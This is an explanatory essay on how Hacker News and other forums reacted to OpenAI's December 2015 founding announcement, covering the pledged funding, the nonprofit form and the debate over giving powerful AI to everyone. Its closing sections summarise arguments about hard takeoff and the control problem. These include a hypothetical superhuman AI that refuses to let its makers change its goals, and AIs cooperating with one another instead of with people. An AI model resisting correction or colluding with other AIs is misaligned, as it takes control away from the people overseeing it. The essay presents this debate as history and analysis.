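# The Hacker News reaction to OpenAI's founding announcement, December 2015

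## The announcement and the forum where it was discussed

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research group. Its founders announced it on Friday 11 December 2015 in a short post on its website, along with $1 billion in pledged funding. The post became that day's top story on Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion forum for programmers and startup founders, and drew 376 comments. Readers could judge OpenAI only by this one-page statement of intent and the reputations of the people named in it, because the group had no work to show yet. Sam Altman, one of its two co-chairs, recalled in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that it did not officially start until early January 2016.

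### The text of the post

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote the post with the rest of the team. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, reprinted it the same day. That copy, *OpenAI Announced* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), described a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company" whose goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Brockman and Sutskever argued that the group could concentrate on doing good because its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that a nonprofit could build value for everyone rather than for shareholders.

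Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, because AI had surprised its own researchers before. The field's pioneers expected that a machine able to play chess would reveal the methods behind human-level intelligence, but the chess programs turned out to be good for little besides chess. Then deep learning, a decades-old technique in which a network adapts itself to data instead of following hand-written rules, began to give the best results in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Brockman and Sutskever wanted a leading research institution to be in place by the time human-level AI came within reach, one able to put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest.

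The announcement covered the dangers of human-level AI in half a sentence, which said that the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly" was as hard to imagine as the benefit it could bring. It proposed no research programme for preventing that damage. A few days later, Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers, told Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, that the group was not actively working on AI safety at that point and that much of the research it had in mind looked conventional.

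The post was more careful about openness than its readers may have noticed. It said researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would collaborate freely with other institutions and expected to work with companies on new technologies. The only firm promise was to share any patents with the world. Karpathy told Fan that the group was "not obligated to share everything" but would share by default. The press quickly dropped the distinction between encouraging publication and requiring it. By early evening on launch day, *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) had reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available.

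Sutskever, a deep-learning specialist from Google, was research director. Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. The other founding members were Karpathy, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba. The advisers were the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Alan Kay, the robot-learning researchers Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine, and Vishal Sikka, then chief executive of the Indian technology firm Infosys. Altman co-chaired OpenAI with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

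The post listed nine donors. Six were individuals:

- Sam Altman
- Greg Brockman
- Elon Musk
- Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn
- Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator
- Peter Thiel, the investor

The others were Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud-computing business), Infosys and YC Research, the research arm of Y Combinator.

Brockman and Sutskever wrote that these funders had together committed $1 billion, and that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. They did not say how much each donor had pledged or when the money would be paid, and the donors eventually paid far less. Reporters handled the qualification about spending no better than the one about publishing. Higginbotham wrote that technology giants had banded together to "invest" $1 billion, though the post described donations. Fan called the billion "initial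 funding", which is nearly the opposite of what the founders had written.

Even so, the $1 billion pledge was very large compared with existing funding for work on the long-term dangers of AI. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an August 2015 survey by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers, a hundredth of the pledge to OpenAI. The comparison slightly favors OpenAI, since those groups studied risk and OpenAI meant to do AI research in general.

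### "As is possible safely"

One sentence of the post exists in two versions. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and, in the Future of Life Institute's reprint, "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The same wording appears in *Introducing OpenAI* (Durusau, 2015), where the blogger Patrick Durusau copied the whole post at 11:55 that night, and in the passage that MIT Technology Review quoted on 12 December in *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*.

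The copy now on the company's site, OpenAI (2015), is still dated 11 December 2015, but the sentence now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without "safely". The Twitter handle has also changed from @open_ai to @OpenAI, a contact email address is gone, and a paragraph break has moved. The page doesn't mention or explain any revision.

The shorter wording, without "safely", was in circulation within a week of the launch. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted it on 17 December 2015 in *Should AI Be Open?*, a long criticism of the project on Slate Star Codex. His quotation is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's site displayed that day, because he quoted loosely. He also changed "advance" to "advancing" and joined two separate sentences with an ellipsis.

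The early copies of the announcement matter most for understanding the Hacker News thread. Two reprints from 11 December and a quotation from the next day agree, so a commenter who opened the link that Friday most likely read a sentence in which safety limited how widely AI should spread. That limit is missing from the version now on OpenAI's site, so a reader who follows the link today will see a different text from the one some commenters were probably arguing with.

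### AI research in late 2015

The founders timed the announcement for the second-to-last day of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems in Montreal, the field's largest technical meeting. According to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI turns 10 today* (2025), they had been planning for months, and a meeting at the Rosewood Sand Hill hotel in July had brought in many of the early staff.

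MIT Technology Review's reporter spent the week in Montreal and found many researchers starting to think about the long-term consequences of their work. A symposium covered subjects from unemployment to the survival of the human race, but most of the technical programme was about improvements to existing machine-learning methods. The reporter thought that deep learning had done amazing things for image and voice recognition, but that matching even a toddler's intelligence would probably take much more. That was a reasonable view at the time, and a reader who held it could see the human-level AI the founders talked about as a distant concern.

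OpenAI immediately had to compete for researchers. Karpathy told Fan that a small number of labs and large companies, including Google, were hiring many of the people who did groundbreaking work. Google had bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014. Google had also released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, and Facebook was helping to improve an older open library called Torch. Karpathy called such tools "tiny specks" of the companies' research. He said they helped other people do research but were not results that others could build on. He granted that the industrial labs had a good recent record of publishing, which he attributed partly to the number of former academics on their staff, but he thought the companies had no strong incentive to share. He named OpenAI's nonprofit form and the quality of its team as its main attractions for recruits, and he had joined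 mostly because of who else was joining.

Altman had already warned about AI in a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, where he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine was more likely to be indifferent to people than evil, and that it could wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals can make use of resources that people are using. He thought progress might look slow and then go "vertical" as software improved itself, though it might also be gradual.

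In the sequel, which a later linkpost, *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, reprints in full, Altman called for government regulation. He wanted governments to watch for groups making unusual progress and have companies periodically show regulators their current capabilities. Past a certain point, governments should require safeguards, such as doing the work on computers cut off from any network. He also wanted them to fund research by groups that complied. The December post includes none of these proposals and does not mention government. Anyone who had followed Altman that year would have seen him go from asking the state to slow down "the bad guys" to founding a laboratory.

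### Hacker News and Y Combinator

Hacker News users submit links, and other users who like a link can click an arrow to add a point to its score. Each link has its own page of comments, called a thread, where people can reply to the story or to one another, with each reply nested under the comment it answers. Users who have earned enough votes of their own can downvote comments, but not stories, and a comment that loses votes fades to grey.

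Hacker News's own list of frequently asked questions gives the basic ranking rule. The software divides a story's points by a power of the time since someone submitted it:

score = points / (age)^g

Here g is a fixed exponent that *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) calls "gravity". The larger it is, the faster a story sinks, so a link stays at the top only while it gains votes fast enough to offset its age. The software recalculates a story's position when somebody upvotes it, and every 30 seconds it also rechecks a random story from the top 50. User flags, penalties for overheated discussions and moderators' decisions can also push a story down.

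Hacker News asks users, in the same FAQ, to upvote what they find "intellectually interesting", so points don't necessarily show approval. Someone who thought OpenAI was a terrible idea could still have upvoted the announcement to get it discussed. Threads close to new comments after two weeks. If that rule already applied in 2015, every comment on the announcement was written that December, without the benefit of hindsight.

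The forum was not neutral, however, because Y Combinator (YC) owns and funds it. YC invests small sums in many young companies, and Altman was its president in 2015. In October of that year, he started YC Research for work that he thought suited startups badly, including technology that "shouldn't be owned by any one company". In *YC Research*, Altman (2015) said he was contributing $10 million of his own money and promised a first group within a month or two. He then took questions about the plan on Hacker News. He would not name the research areas but assured users that they were interesting, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman talks YC Research, stock options and coffee*.

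OpenAI was that first group. Y Combinator's *OpenAI* (2015), a two-sentence notice from the day of the launch, called it "affiliated" with YC Research. Brockman and Sutskever listed YC Research among the donors, while Karpathy told Fan that OpenAI "is, or will become, one of the labs" under it. The founders do not seem to have settled the relationship, or at least how to describe it. The personal ties were clearer. Besides Altman, they included two Y Combinator co-founders, Livingston and Trevor Blackwell, the latter a founding member of OpenAI.

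The announcement went before an audience that the co-chair's own firm, YC, had gathered, which may have tilted the discussion. Hacker News says its staff are editorially independent and moderate less, not more, when YC or one of its companies is the subject, though this is the owner's own account. The site does favour YC in some ways, such as by placing its startups' launches on the front page. Placement brings a story readers, but it cannot by itself produce a thousand upvotes. Bias more likely came from the audience itself, since many regulars had founded a startup, hoped to, or worked for one, and had first known Altman as an investor.

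### The size of the thread

The best count of the thread's votes and comments comes from Karpathy (2025), *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*. In December 2025, Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote a program to collect the 30 front-page stories, with their comments, from each day of December 2015, and had a language model grade the discussions with hindsight. The vote and comment totals are data from the forum, but the grades are subjective ratings generated by the model.

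*HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025) lists "Introducing OpenAI" first for 11 December, with 1,107 points and 376 comments. (The thread is item 10720176 on the forum, according to the user jasonthorsness in a comment on Karpathy's project.) The journalist Steven Levy's interview with Altman and Musk came second, with 344 points and 171 comments. A question-and-answer thread with an immigration lawyer who worked for YC came fifth. Three of the day's top five stories thus had some connection with YC, the forum's owner.

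The score was high even for a top story. By Karpathy's count, the leading link on 1 December, about a developer leaving Apple's Mac App Store, had 884 points, and the leading story on 16 December, about a hacker building a self-driving car, had 949. The number of comments on the OpenAI thread was large but not unusual for the month. Both of those stories drew more, with 401 and 447, and an essay about students and universities on the 1 December page drew 672.

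The announcement still drew far more comments than some later OpenAI news with a similar score. Altman posted a few of the group's releases to the forum himself. Hacker News's list of his submissions includes OpenAI Universe, a software platform for training AI systems, from December 2016. That link received 1,021 points and 129 comments, about a third as many comments as the announcement. Universe was something people could download and try, while the announcement gave readers more to argue about, with a billion dollars, a nonprofit and a theory about who ought to own AI.

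## What commenters made of the money, the nonprofit form and the founders' motives

The evidence for how people reacted to the money and the founders' motives comes from outside the Hacker News thread. Some of it is from another forum, whose members had worried about advanced AI for years, and the rest is from the business press and Slashdot, an older technology news site. It therefore can't show how opinion divided on Hacker News or whether OpenAI's founders replied there.

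Some people used both Hacker News and the AI-risk forum. One forum member commented on Hacker News about whether "AI for everyone" would be a good thing, then shared the link on the forum. Another replied that the comment had impressed them enough to look up its author, who turned out to be a fellow member. A third complained that the Hacker News commenters held strong opinions about AI safety without feeling they needed any expertise. This was one person's view, from a forum that specialised in the subject, and the member didn't say what those opinions were.

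Karpathy's machine grading adds little. His *Hall of Fame* ranks that month's commenters by their average grade and gives a one-line verdict on each remark. The top sixteen were graded on remarks from 11 December about Telegram's encryption and the Dow–DuPont merger, among other things, but on none about OpenAI.

### What a billion dollars would buy

Steven Levy's interview with Altman and Musk, *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015), was more specific than the announcement about when the donors would pay. It described a pledge of more than a billion dollars, payable over a long period. Fortune (2015) wrote of "the $1 billion donated", which implies that the donors had already given the money and could no longer slow or drop their pledges.

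Levy's description turned out to be more accurate. In response to a lawsuit from Musk, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else, and that announcing $1 billion had been his idea.

Members of the AI-risk forum seem to have taken the billion at face value and argued about whether it was a lot. One of them thought that a project of that size, even spread over its lifetime, was big enough to alarm people. Another had expected the sentence to end the other way. Silicon Valley was "awash with cash", this person replied: Mark Zuckerberg had paid $22 billion for a company with 70 employees, and Apple had $200 billion in the bank. (The Hacker News front page that day also had a link titled "Capital Is No Longer Scarce", which drew 117 comments, by Karpathy's count.)

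A billion dollars was a small sum for Apple but a huge one compared with the budget of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that many on the AI-risk forum supported. MIRI was running a fundraiser that week, and one member noted unhappily that it was collecting "10s and 20s" while a large sum went to a project they didn't yet trust.

More usefully, one commenter argued that deep learning probably already had plenty of money but too few talented people, in which case another billion dollars would not speed the field up much. Any acceleration would have to come from researchers being better connected and more open with one another. On that view, the money's most immediate effect would be to move scarce researchers from one employer to another. That fits Karpathy's account of the hiring market, though it assumes that progress depended mainly on researchers rather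 than on the computers they could afford.

Forum members also discussed what OpenAI's arrival meant for people who gave to MIRI. One argued that if the two groups did the same work, diminishing returns would make each further dollar to MIRI worth less. But if OpenAI sped up AI without much thought for safety, MIRI's work would become more urgent, and its supporters should quickly give more. The member wasn't sure which case applied. Another member had increased their quarterly donation to MIRI by 5 percent of their income since hearing the news.

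### Why a nonprofit

OpenAI's announcement presented the nonprofit form partly as a reason to join. OpenAI believed that its goal and structure were right, and hoped that this was what mattered most to "the best in the field". The technology analyst Ben Thompson read the announcement as a manifesto or a recruiting ad for top researchers, according to Higginbotham (2015) in *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI*.

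As an ad, the announcement appealed to at least one researcher at a rival. Sebastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft, called the launch "absolutely wonderful news" and felt he was watching history being made. Fast Company Middle East quotes him without saying where he wrote it. He joined OpenAI in October 2024, nearly nine years after the launch.

A nonprofit was not an obvious choice for Brockman and Altman. Karpathy told the Future of Life Institute that Brockman, who had left Stripe that year, was considering a research-focused AI startup when he began asking around for good researchers. Altman became very interested at about the same time. Both men came from startups, and outsiders wondered why they had not founded another one.

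Harvard Business Review ran an article on that puzzle, and a user called hype7 submitted it to Slashdot, where it drew 167 comments. In *Is OpenAI Solving the Wrong Problem?*, hype7 summarized the article's argument that some of the century's most successful technologists were opting out of the system that had made them successful. This implied that they could do more good outside capitalism than within it, which was quite a statement from people at the top of it.

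OpenAI's founders were more likely to have chosen a nonprofit because misuse of AI could do so much harm than because AI was so young that a profit motive would slow it down. As a commentator pointed out that week, the second reason applied just as well to the founders' other ventures, yet Musk had put electric cars and rockets into for-profit companies.

That makes the choice of form easier to understand, but the article also raised the question of whether one organization without a profit motive would be enough if the system around it was broken. OpenAI could free its own researchers from the need to make money, but it couldn't do the same for Google or Facebook, with which it had to compete for staff.

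Members of the AI-risk forum wanted to know why Altman hadn't funded MIRI, a nonprofit they already liked. He had talked so much about AI risk in the preceding months that one member had been sure he was working out a deal with MIRI. The replies were fairly generous to him. One person wrote that MIRI was more of a think tank and its abstract work was hard to measure, so an organization that did practical research would fill an empty niche. Starting a new organization would also give the founders more control and let them hire researchers they believed in.

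Another member made a stronger case for building AI before trying to make it safe. They argued that a funder can judge work in mathematics or physics fairly easily, but could back the wrong AI safety research for years and never find out. OpenAI could avoid this problem at first by doing ordinary AI work instead. That would produce solid, measurable results, and these would keep the organization going and attract the best researchers, which was "half the battle".

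The same commenter expected the plan to run into difficulty over safety. Wealthy and influential people might do well enough running a lab that produced measurable results, but to contribute to safety they would have to hand control to the people with the correct opinions, and they had no way to tell who those people were. If Altman or Musk held a false belief about AI safety, nobody could run an experiment to prove it to them.

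This is a better objection than the general suspicion of billionaires, because it applies even if every founder was sincere. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a benefit to humanity, and the announcement gave no procedure for that. Commenters worried about who would run OpenAI and how well, but they do not seem to have asked whether it would stay a nonprofit.

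### Why these donors were paying

Fear of AI was the motive the founders stated most openly. Musk had tweeted in 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Altman had written at length about the danger in February 2015. But Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, wrote that the prospect of machines dominating humankind did not frighten him, perhaps because he had studied history, which suggested that people eventually harness technology. He added that he might have thought differently if he had made his career in computer science, as the founders had.

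It was harder to explain why people frightened of AI had announced a lab with no safety programme. One member of the AI-risk forum proposed that the founders had left it out to bring so many backers together. A mission statement focused on safety, or a prominent place for someone from the forum's own circles, would have made that harder. This reading is clever but convenient, since it turns the missing programme into a sign that the founders cared. The plainer explanation is that they wanted to do AI research and expected to have time to deal with the dangers later.

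The same commenter wrote that people would see a billion-dollar effort with such prominent backers as "nothing other than a power-grab" unless it came with a lot of talk about openness. Even then, the commenter added, it would still be a power-grab, only a less threatening one. The commenter did not mean this as a condemnation, and went on to consider how a world with many AIs might turn out tolerably well. Another member thought the founders were sincerely trying to avoid an arms race, and that avoiding one could be worth some extra speed in the short run.

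Another possible motive was rivalry with the big technology companies. Levy introduced OpenAI as entering a field where Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and even Toyota were already scrambling to hire researchers. On the AI-risk forum, one commenter found it interesting that neither Google nor Facebook was among the donors, though both had open-sourced AI software in the previous month and a half. The donors did include Amazon Web Services and Infosys, and the commenter had seen an article the day before about a new Infosys strategy that relied heavily on AI.

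The commenter didn't accuse either company of anything, but both may have had a commercial interest. AI labs need a lot of computing power, which Amazon Web Services could sell them, and Infosys would have had good reason to stay close to leading researchers. These motives don't explain why the individual donors contributed, and their names got most of the attention.

The harshest remark about those individuals was that they suffered from "billionaire arrogance". The commenter who made it was appalled by the plan to give everyone powerful AI, and blamed the plan on billionaires' tendency to take their wealth as proof that they are the cleverest people in the world, when it really shows that they were lucky. Another commenter replied that wealth was better evidence of determination than of luck, and doubted that billionaires thought themselves the cleverest people alive. This commenter thought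 that billionaires, like everyone else, had too much faith in their own opinions on subjects outside their expertise, but "just get listened to more".

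## The argument over giving powerful AI to everyone

In Steven Levy's interview *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers*, published on the day of the launch, Musk and Altman explained why they wanted AI to spread widely. Levy's introduction described a venture that "vows to make its results public" so that machines more intelligent than people need not lead to a dystopia. By Karpathy's figures, the interview's Hacker News thread drew about one comment for every two points, compared with one for every three on the announcement's thread, so the interview may have given readers more to argue about.

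### Levy's "Dr. Evil" question

Musk told Levy that some people favored many AIs and others a small number, and that the founders thought "probably many is good". He also wanted AI tied to the will of individual people. Altman said that AI should be freely available to everyone, and contrasted this with a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. In an email to Musk that June, Altman had suggested a similar mission of creating the first general AI and using it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

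According to the long extract in Scott Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex, Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but said it would be open source and usable by everyone instead of just by Google. Anything the group developed would be available to all, and people who adapted it would not have to share their versions. This went much further than the announcement, which only encouraged researchers to publish and, in its original wording, called for AI to be spread as widely as "is possible safely".

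Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil, the villain of the Austin Powers films, and used its work. Musk called this an excellent question that the founders had "debated quite a bit". Altman answered that most humans are good and together can contain the few who are not, and that many AIs would probably stop "the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He thought it much more dangerous for one supreme AI to fall into Dr. Evil's hands or go wrong by itself, because nothing could counteract it.

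Musk also said in the interview that the best defense against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have "AI superpower". Altman expected the project to take decades and was not worried about anything like *The Terminator* in the short term.

Altman's analogy holds only if the defenders' AIs are roughly as powerful as Dr. Evil's and do what their owners want. Stopping an attack also can't take vastly more resources than launching one, and the defenders need time to act. Critics soon challenged all of these assumptions.

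### Attacks that cost less than their defenses

The arguments that follow come from outside Hacker News. Some are from individual writers, and others are from *[Link] Introducing OpenAI*, a thread on LessWrong, the AI-risk forum that had discussed the founders' motives.

The member who had complained about Hacker News commenters' lack of expertise feared that OpenAI would turn safety into a political issue, like global warming. They thought it was a research problem on which only experts' opinions mattered. But they also doubted that funders could tell good safety research from bad, which makes it hard to say who the experts are. Whether everyone should have powerful AI is also partly a question about who should hold power, and programmers on Hacker News had as much right to an opinion on that as anyone.

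One LessWrong commenter, who called the founders' plan a "terrible, terrible, terrible idea", pointed out that anyone with a capable AI could ask it how to make chemical or biological weapons, or how to break into computer systems. Some attacks have no defense, the commenter wrote, and defending against the others usually takes far more resources than attacking. A bomber can pick a building with little protection, while the authorities have to think about every building. If a single success can do terrible damage, it doesn't help much that most people are good.

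One reader made this objection more briefly, with a joke about grey goo, the imagined result of tiny machines copying themselves until they have consumed the planet. The reader asked whether, if Dr. Evil built such a machine, somebody else would build one to turn the goo "a nicer color".

Defenders also have to notice an attack before they can respond to it. Nobody can drop an atomic bomb on a country without its people noticing. But a person could ask an AI how to get what they wanted without arousing suspicion, such as by making the result look natural or casting the blame on someone else. The commenter who raised this point asked how anyone would punish such an attack.

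Free software also would not make everyone equally powerful, since OpenAI had no plan to supply the hardware to run it. One reader noted that whoever owned the most processors could run the most copies and would therefore have the most power.

Many critics compared AI to weapons of mass destruction. One LessWrong member likened the plan to giving everybody a nuclear reactor and instructions for making a bomb. Another first thought of giving everyone equal access to bioweapons, but admitted that this comparison was "not entirely fair". A blogger asked in *Will OpenAI Inadvertently Create the Problem It Is Trying to Solve* (26 December 2015) whether people would be safe if a few bad guys had nuclear bombs but more good guys had them too. The blogger had started worrying about a killer AI only after OpenAI was founded.

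The blogger conceded that AI differs from nuclear technology. An AI that can find a weakness in a computer system can also help its owner repair it, while a bomb is of little use for stopping another bomb. The argument about the difficulty of defense is stronger than the comparison with bombs because it accounts for this defensive use and depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more.

### The careful and the careless

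Alexander's essay, *Should AI Be Open?*, drew 798 responses on his own site, more than the two Hacker News threads combined. It opens with a parable set in 1920, in which elites who fear that one nation will monopolize the atomic bomb develop a version that anybody can build from Model T parts. A mistake in building it usually destroys half the world. The elites send the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

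Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong thing to worry about, because that worry took for granted that somebody could control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. He thought such control would be much better than anyone could reasonably expect. He imagined instead a race between two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test hers for as long as it takes, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first.

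Dr. Amoral can build an AI sooner than Dr. Good by skipping years of testing. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving her enough of a lead to be careful. But if she publishes her discoveries along the way, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the machine while she is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how fast everyone moves.

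A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, repeated the point that sharing results helps people who care less about safety. It added that if OpenAI was working on anything relevant to superintelligence, its existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. This objection would apply even if OpenAI kept its results secret.

Alexander's argument is strongest if there is a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his illustration, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. In that case, giving everyone an AI would be pointless. There would be hardly any time between the first useful systems and the point where nobody controlled them, so the good AIs could not combine to contain a bad one.

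Alexander's main evidence for this was evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only a few tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He concluded that nearly all the differences in intelligence that matter in practice fall within a narrow range. He also suspected that humans had outstripped chimpanzees through a few crude changes, such as bigger brains, and that the size of the birth canal had limited how big brains could get. Computers have no such limit. Once researchers had the basic principles, they might reach human intelligence by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many.

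This evidence is weaker than it looks. People who made spears a few tens of thousands of years ago had brains much like ours, so the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came mostly from knowledge that built up over generations. That shows how much a species can achieve once it can accumulate knowledge, which is alarming enough, but it doesn't show that intelligence itself rose sharply. Multiplying the number of neurons by ten also takes much more computing power, which somebody has to supply.

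Alexander's other worry was the control problem, the difficulty of getting a very capable AI to do what its makers intend. He wrote that Google Maps still occasionally told drivers to go over a cliff, despite years of engineering and tens of millions of users. Google could fix such errors, but a system more powerful than its makers might not let them change its goals, even if it understood that they had made a mistake. Testing it when it was only as capable as a cow might reveal little about how it would behave later, since a superhuman AI has many more ways to cause trouble.

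The control problem undermines Altman's analogy. He reasoned that most AIs would be good because most people are, but that only follows if AIs reliably take on their owners' intentions. On LessWrong, someone argued that if giving an AI good values is much harder than making it intelligent, a large group of powerful AIs built at about the same time might not include a single safe one. The AIs might well cooperate with one another rather than with people.

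### The case for openness

The defenders' best reply was that AI would probably improve gradually. A LessWrong member called doubt about a sudden leap "a common and not unreasonable position" and wrote that anyone who held it should prefer many slightly superhuman AIs to one. Alexander accepted much of this. If AI moved slowly past human level, he expected there to be many systems of roughly equal ability, which people could adjust until the systems cooperated well. Who controlled them would then matter a lot, and he thought OpenAI's approach made the most sense in that case.

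Another defender said that the whole point of open source was "distributed oversight". When anyone can read a program, more people can look for its faults, including people its makers would never have hired. That is a real advantage over a secret project, whose staff might miss something. But it works best when faults can be fixed before anyone uses the program for something dangerous, and Dr. Amoral would use it without waiting for the fixes.

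The same person guessed that OpenAI would use the Apache or MIT license, both permissive open-source licenses, and so could stop publishing if that seemed unwise in twenty years. OpenAI could indeed stop, though the license had little to do with it. Such licenses set the terms for using code its owner has already released, and don't oblige the owner to release the next version. Nothing in the announcement obliged OpenAI to keep publishing either, whatever Altman had told Levy. But publication can't be undone, so OpenAI would have to stop before it released the dangerous part.

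One commenter made a more ambitious defense by comparing two ways the future could go wrong. A single AI with almost the right values might gain so much power that its mistakes became permanent, or many AIs might get stuck in destructive competition. The commenter thought that cooperation between AIs could solve much of the second problem. If tens of thousands of people each ran an AI for the values they believed in, the result might be no worse than what a single, imperfect AI would impose. The commenter also worried that nobody could weigh the two dangers fairly, because the choice looked so much like the usual quarrel between left and right.

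One forum member wanted all work on safe AI put under a single person or organization, because projects with slightly different ideas of a friendly AI might end up at war, as Sunni and Shia Muslims had. After objections, the member suggested allowing many projects, with one agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, writing safety guidelines. A skeptic replied that the nuclear system hardly worked, since hydrogen bombs still sat on missiles ready to launch and North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons.

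Ben Goertzel, in *OpenAI — quick thoughts*, called OpenAI "a Very Good Thing" and was glad that its backers had come to favor open-sourcing advanced AI. He was not neutral, because he hoped OpenAI might one day put staff or money into outside open-source projects such as OpenCog.

Bill Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) answered Alexander directly. Hibbard had helped start a petition for openness about what AI is used for and how it works, and he wanted public opinion to turn overwhelmingly against secret, large-scale AI projects. On the speed of takeoff, he pointed to how much computing power he believed the first human-level AI would need. If it needs a very large amount, a careless individual who downloads the plans can't do much with them. A careless government or a rich company still could, because those organizations had the processors.

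### Takeoff speed

Alexander also asked what the founders were trying to prevent. If it was an ordinary monopoly, he noted that Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft after it dominated computing. If it was the rich having better AI, he thought that trivial beside human extinction. He argued that the government could break up a company that grew too powerful, unless the company's AI could defeat the US military before anyone responded. But an AI that improved that quickly would mean a hard takeoff, in which case, he argued, the founders should not be giving their research to Dr. Evil.

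The best part of the essay uses Altman's own fear to argue against his plan. Altman was afraid of a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else". One system can only get that far ahead if it improves too fast for its rivals to catch up, and in that case people who have downloaded last month's code can't catch up either. If progress is slow, competitors should be able to stay fairly close to the leader even without OpenAI's help.

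The founders' plan is both necessary and effective only if progress is fast enough for a secretive leader to pull away, but slow enough for everyone else to keep up once the research is public. This is quite possible, since Google could have used its researchers and computers to build a lead of several years without any sudden leap, and then used that lead to gain a great deal of power. Alexander was too relaxed about this. His answer to the possibility of Google taking over the world was "Fine", though he said he would prefer constitutional government.

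The two sides disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, and less about whether it could be dangerous. Even if AI was easy to control, a hard takeoff would let the first bad actor win before anyone could respond. If it was hard to control but improved slowly, researchers would have time to find the faults, and outside scrutiny could help them. Altman's answer to Levy works least well for the "vertical" progress he had warned of in February.

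Alexander admitted that the founders might know something he didn't. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was intensifying, and he wondered whether OpenAI was a desperate gamble by Dr. Good to get ahead. He hoped OpenAI would have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

### Sutskever's email

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, raised a similar concern in a January 2016 email that reads like an answer to Alexander's essay. He wrote that if there was a hard takeoff and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was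 "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

Sutskever sent the email only weeks after Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. OpenAI did not make the email public until March 2024, when it published a post to show that Musk had understood that the mission did not require OpenAI to open-source human-level AI. The main text of the post ends the quotation from Sutskever with an ellipsis, omitting his statement that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

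Labs have a self-interested reason to be open, because publishing helps them attract researchers. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had shaped Alexander's view of the risks, explained this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). Researchers like to work where they can publish, he wrote, because it builds their reputation, and the most talented young ones have the most to gain.

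Bostrom's conclusions were also close to Sutskever's. He expected greater openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, though its immediate effect would be small because so much research was already public. Later on, sharing code and science could make the race to develop advanced AI so close that a developer couldn't take any safety measure that caused a delay without falling behind. But he thought openness about a lab's goals and safety methods was probably beneficial even in the long run, and a lab could offer that while keeping its code private.

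Sutskever's plan to become less open as AI came closer also depended on takeoff speed. OpenAI would have to recognize that AI was getting close while it still had something important to withhold. If AI improved gradually, OpenAI would probably get some warning. In a hard takeoff, it might publish the results Dr. Amoral needed before it noticed how close AI was.

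## What later documents and events showed

Readers in December 2015 had to guess at the founders' motives, whether the money was real, and how long OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Much of the later evidence comes from the dispute between OpenAI and Musk, who left in 2018 and sued in 2024. Each side has chosen which emails and notes to publish to help its own case.

### The founders' emails

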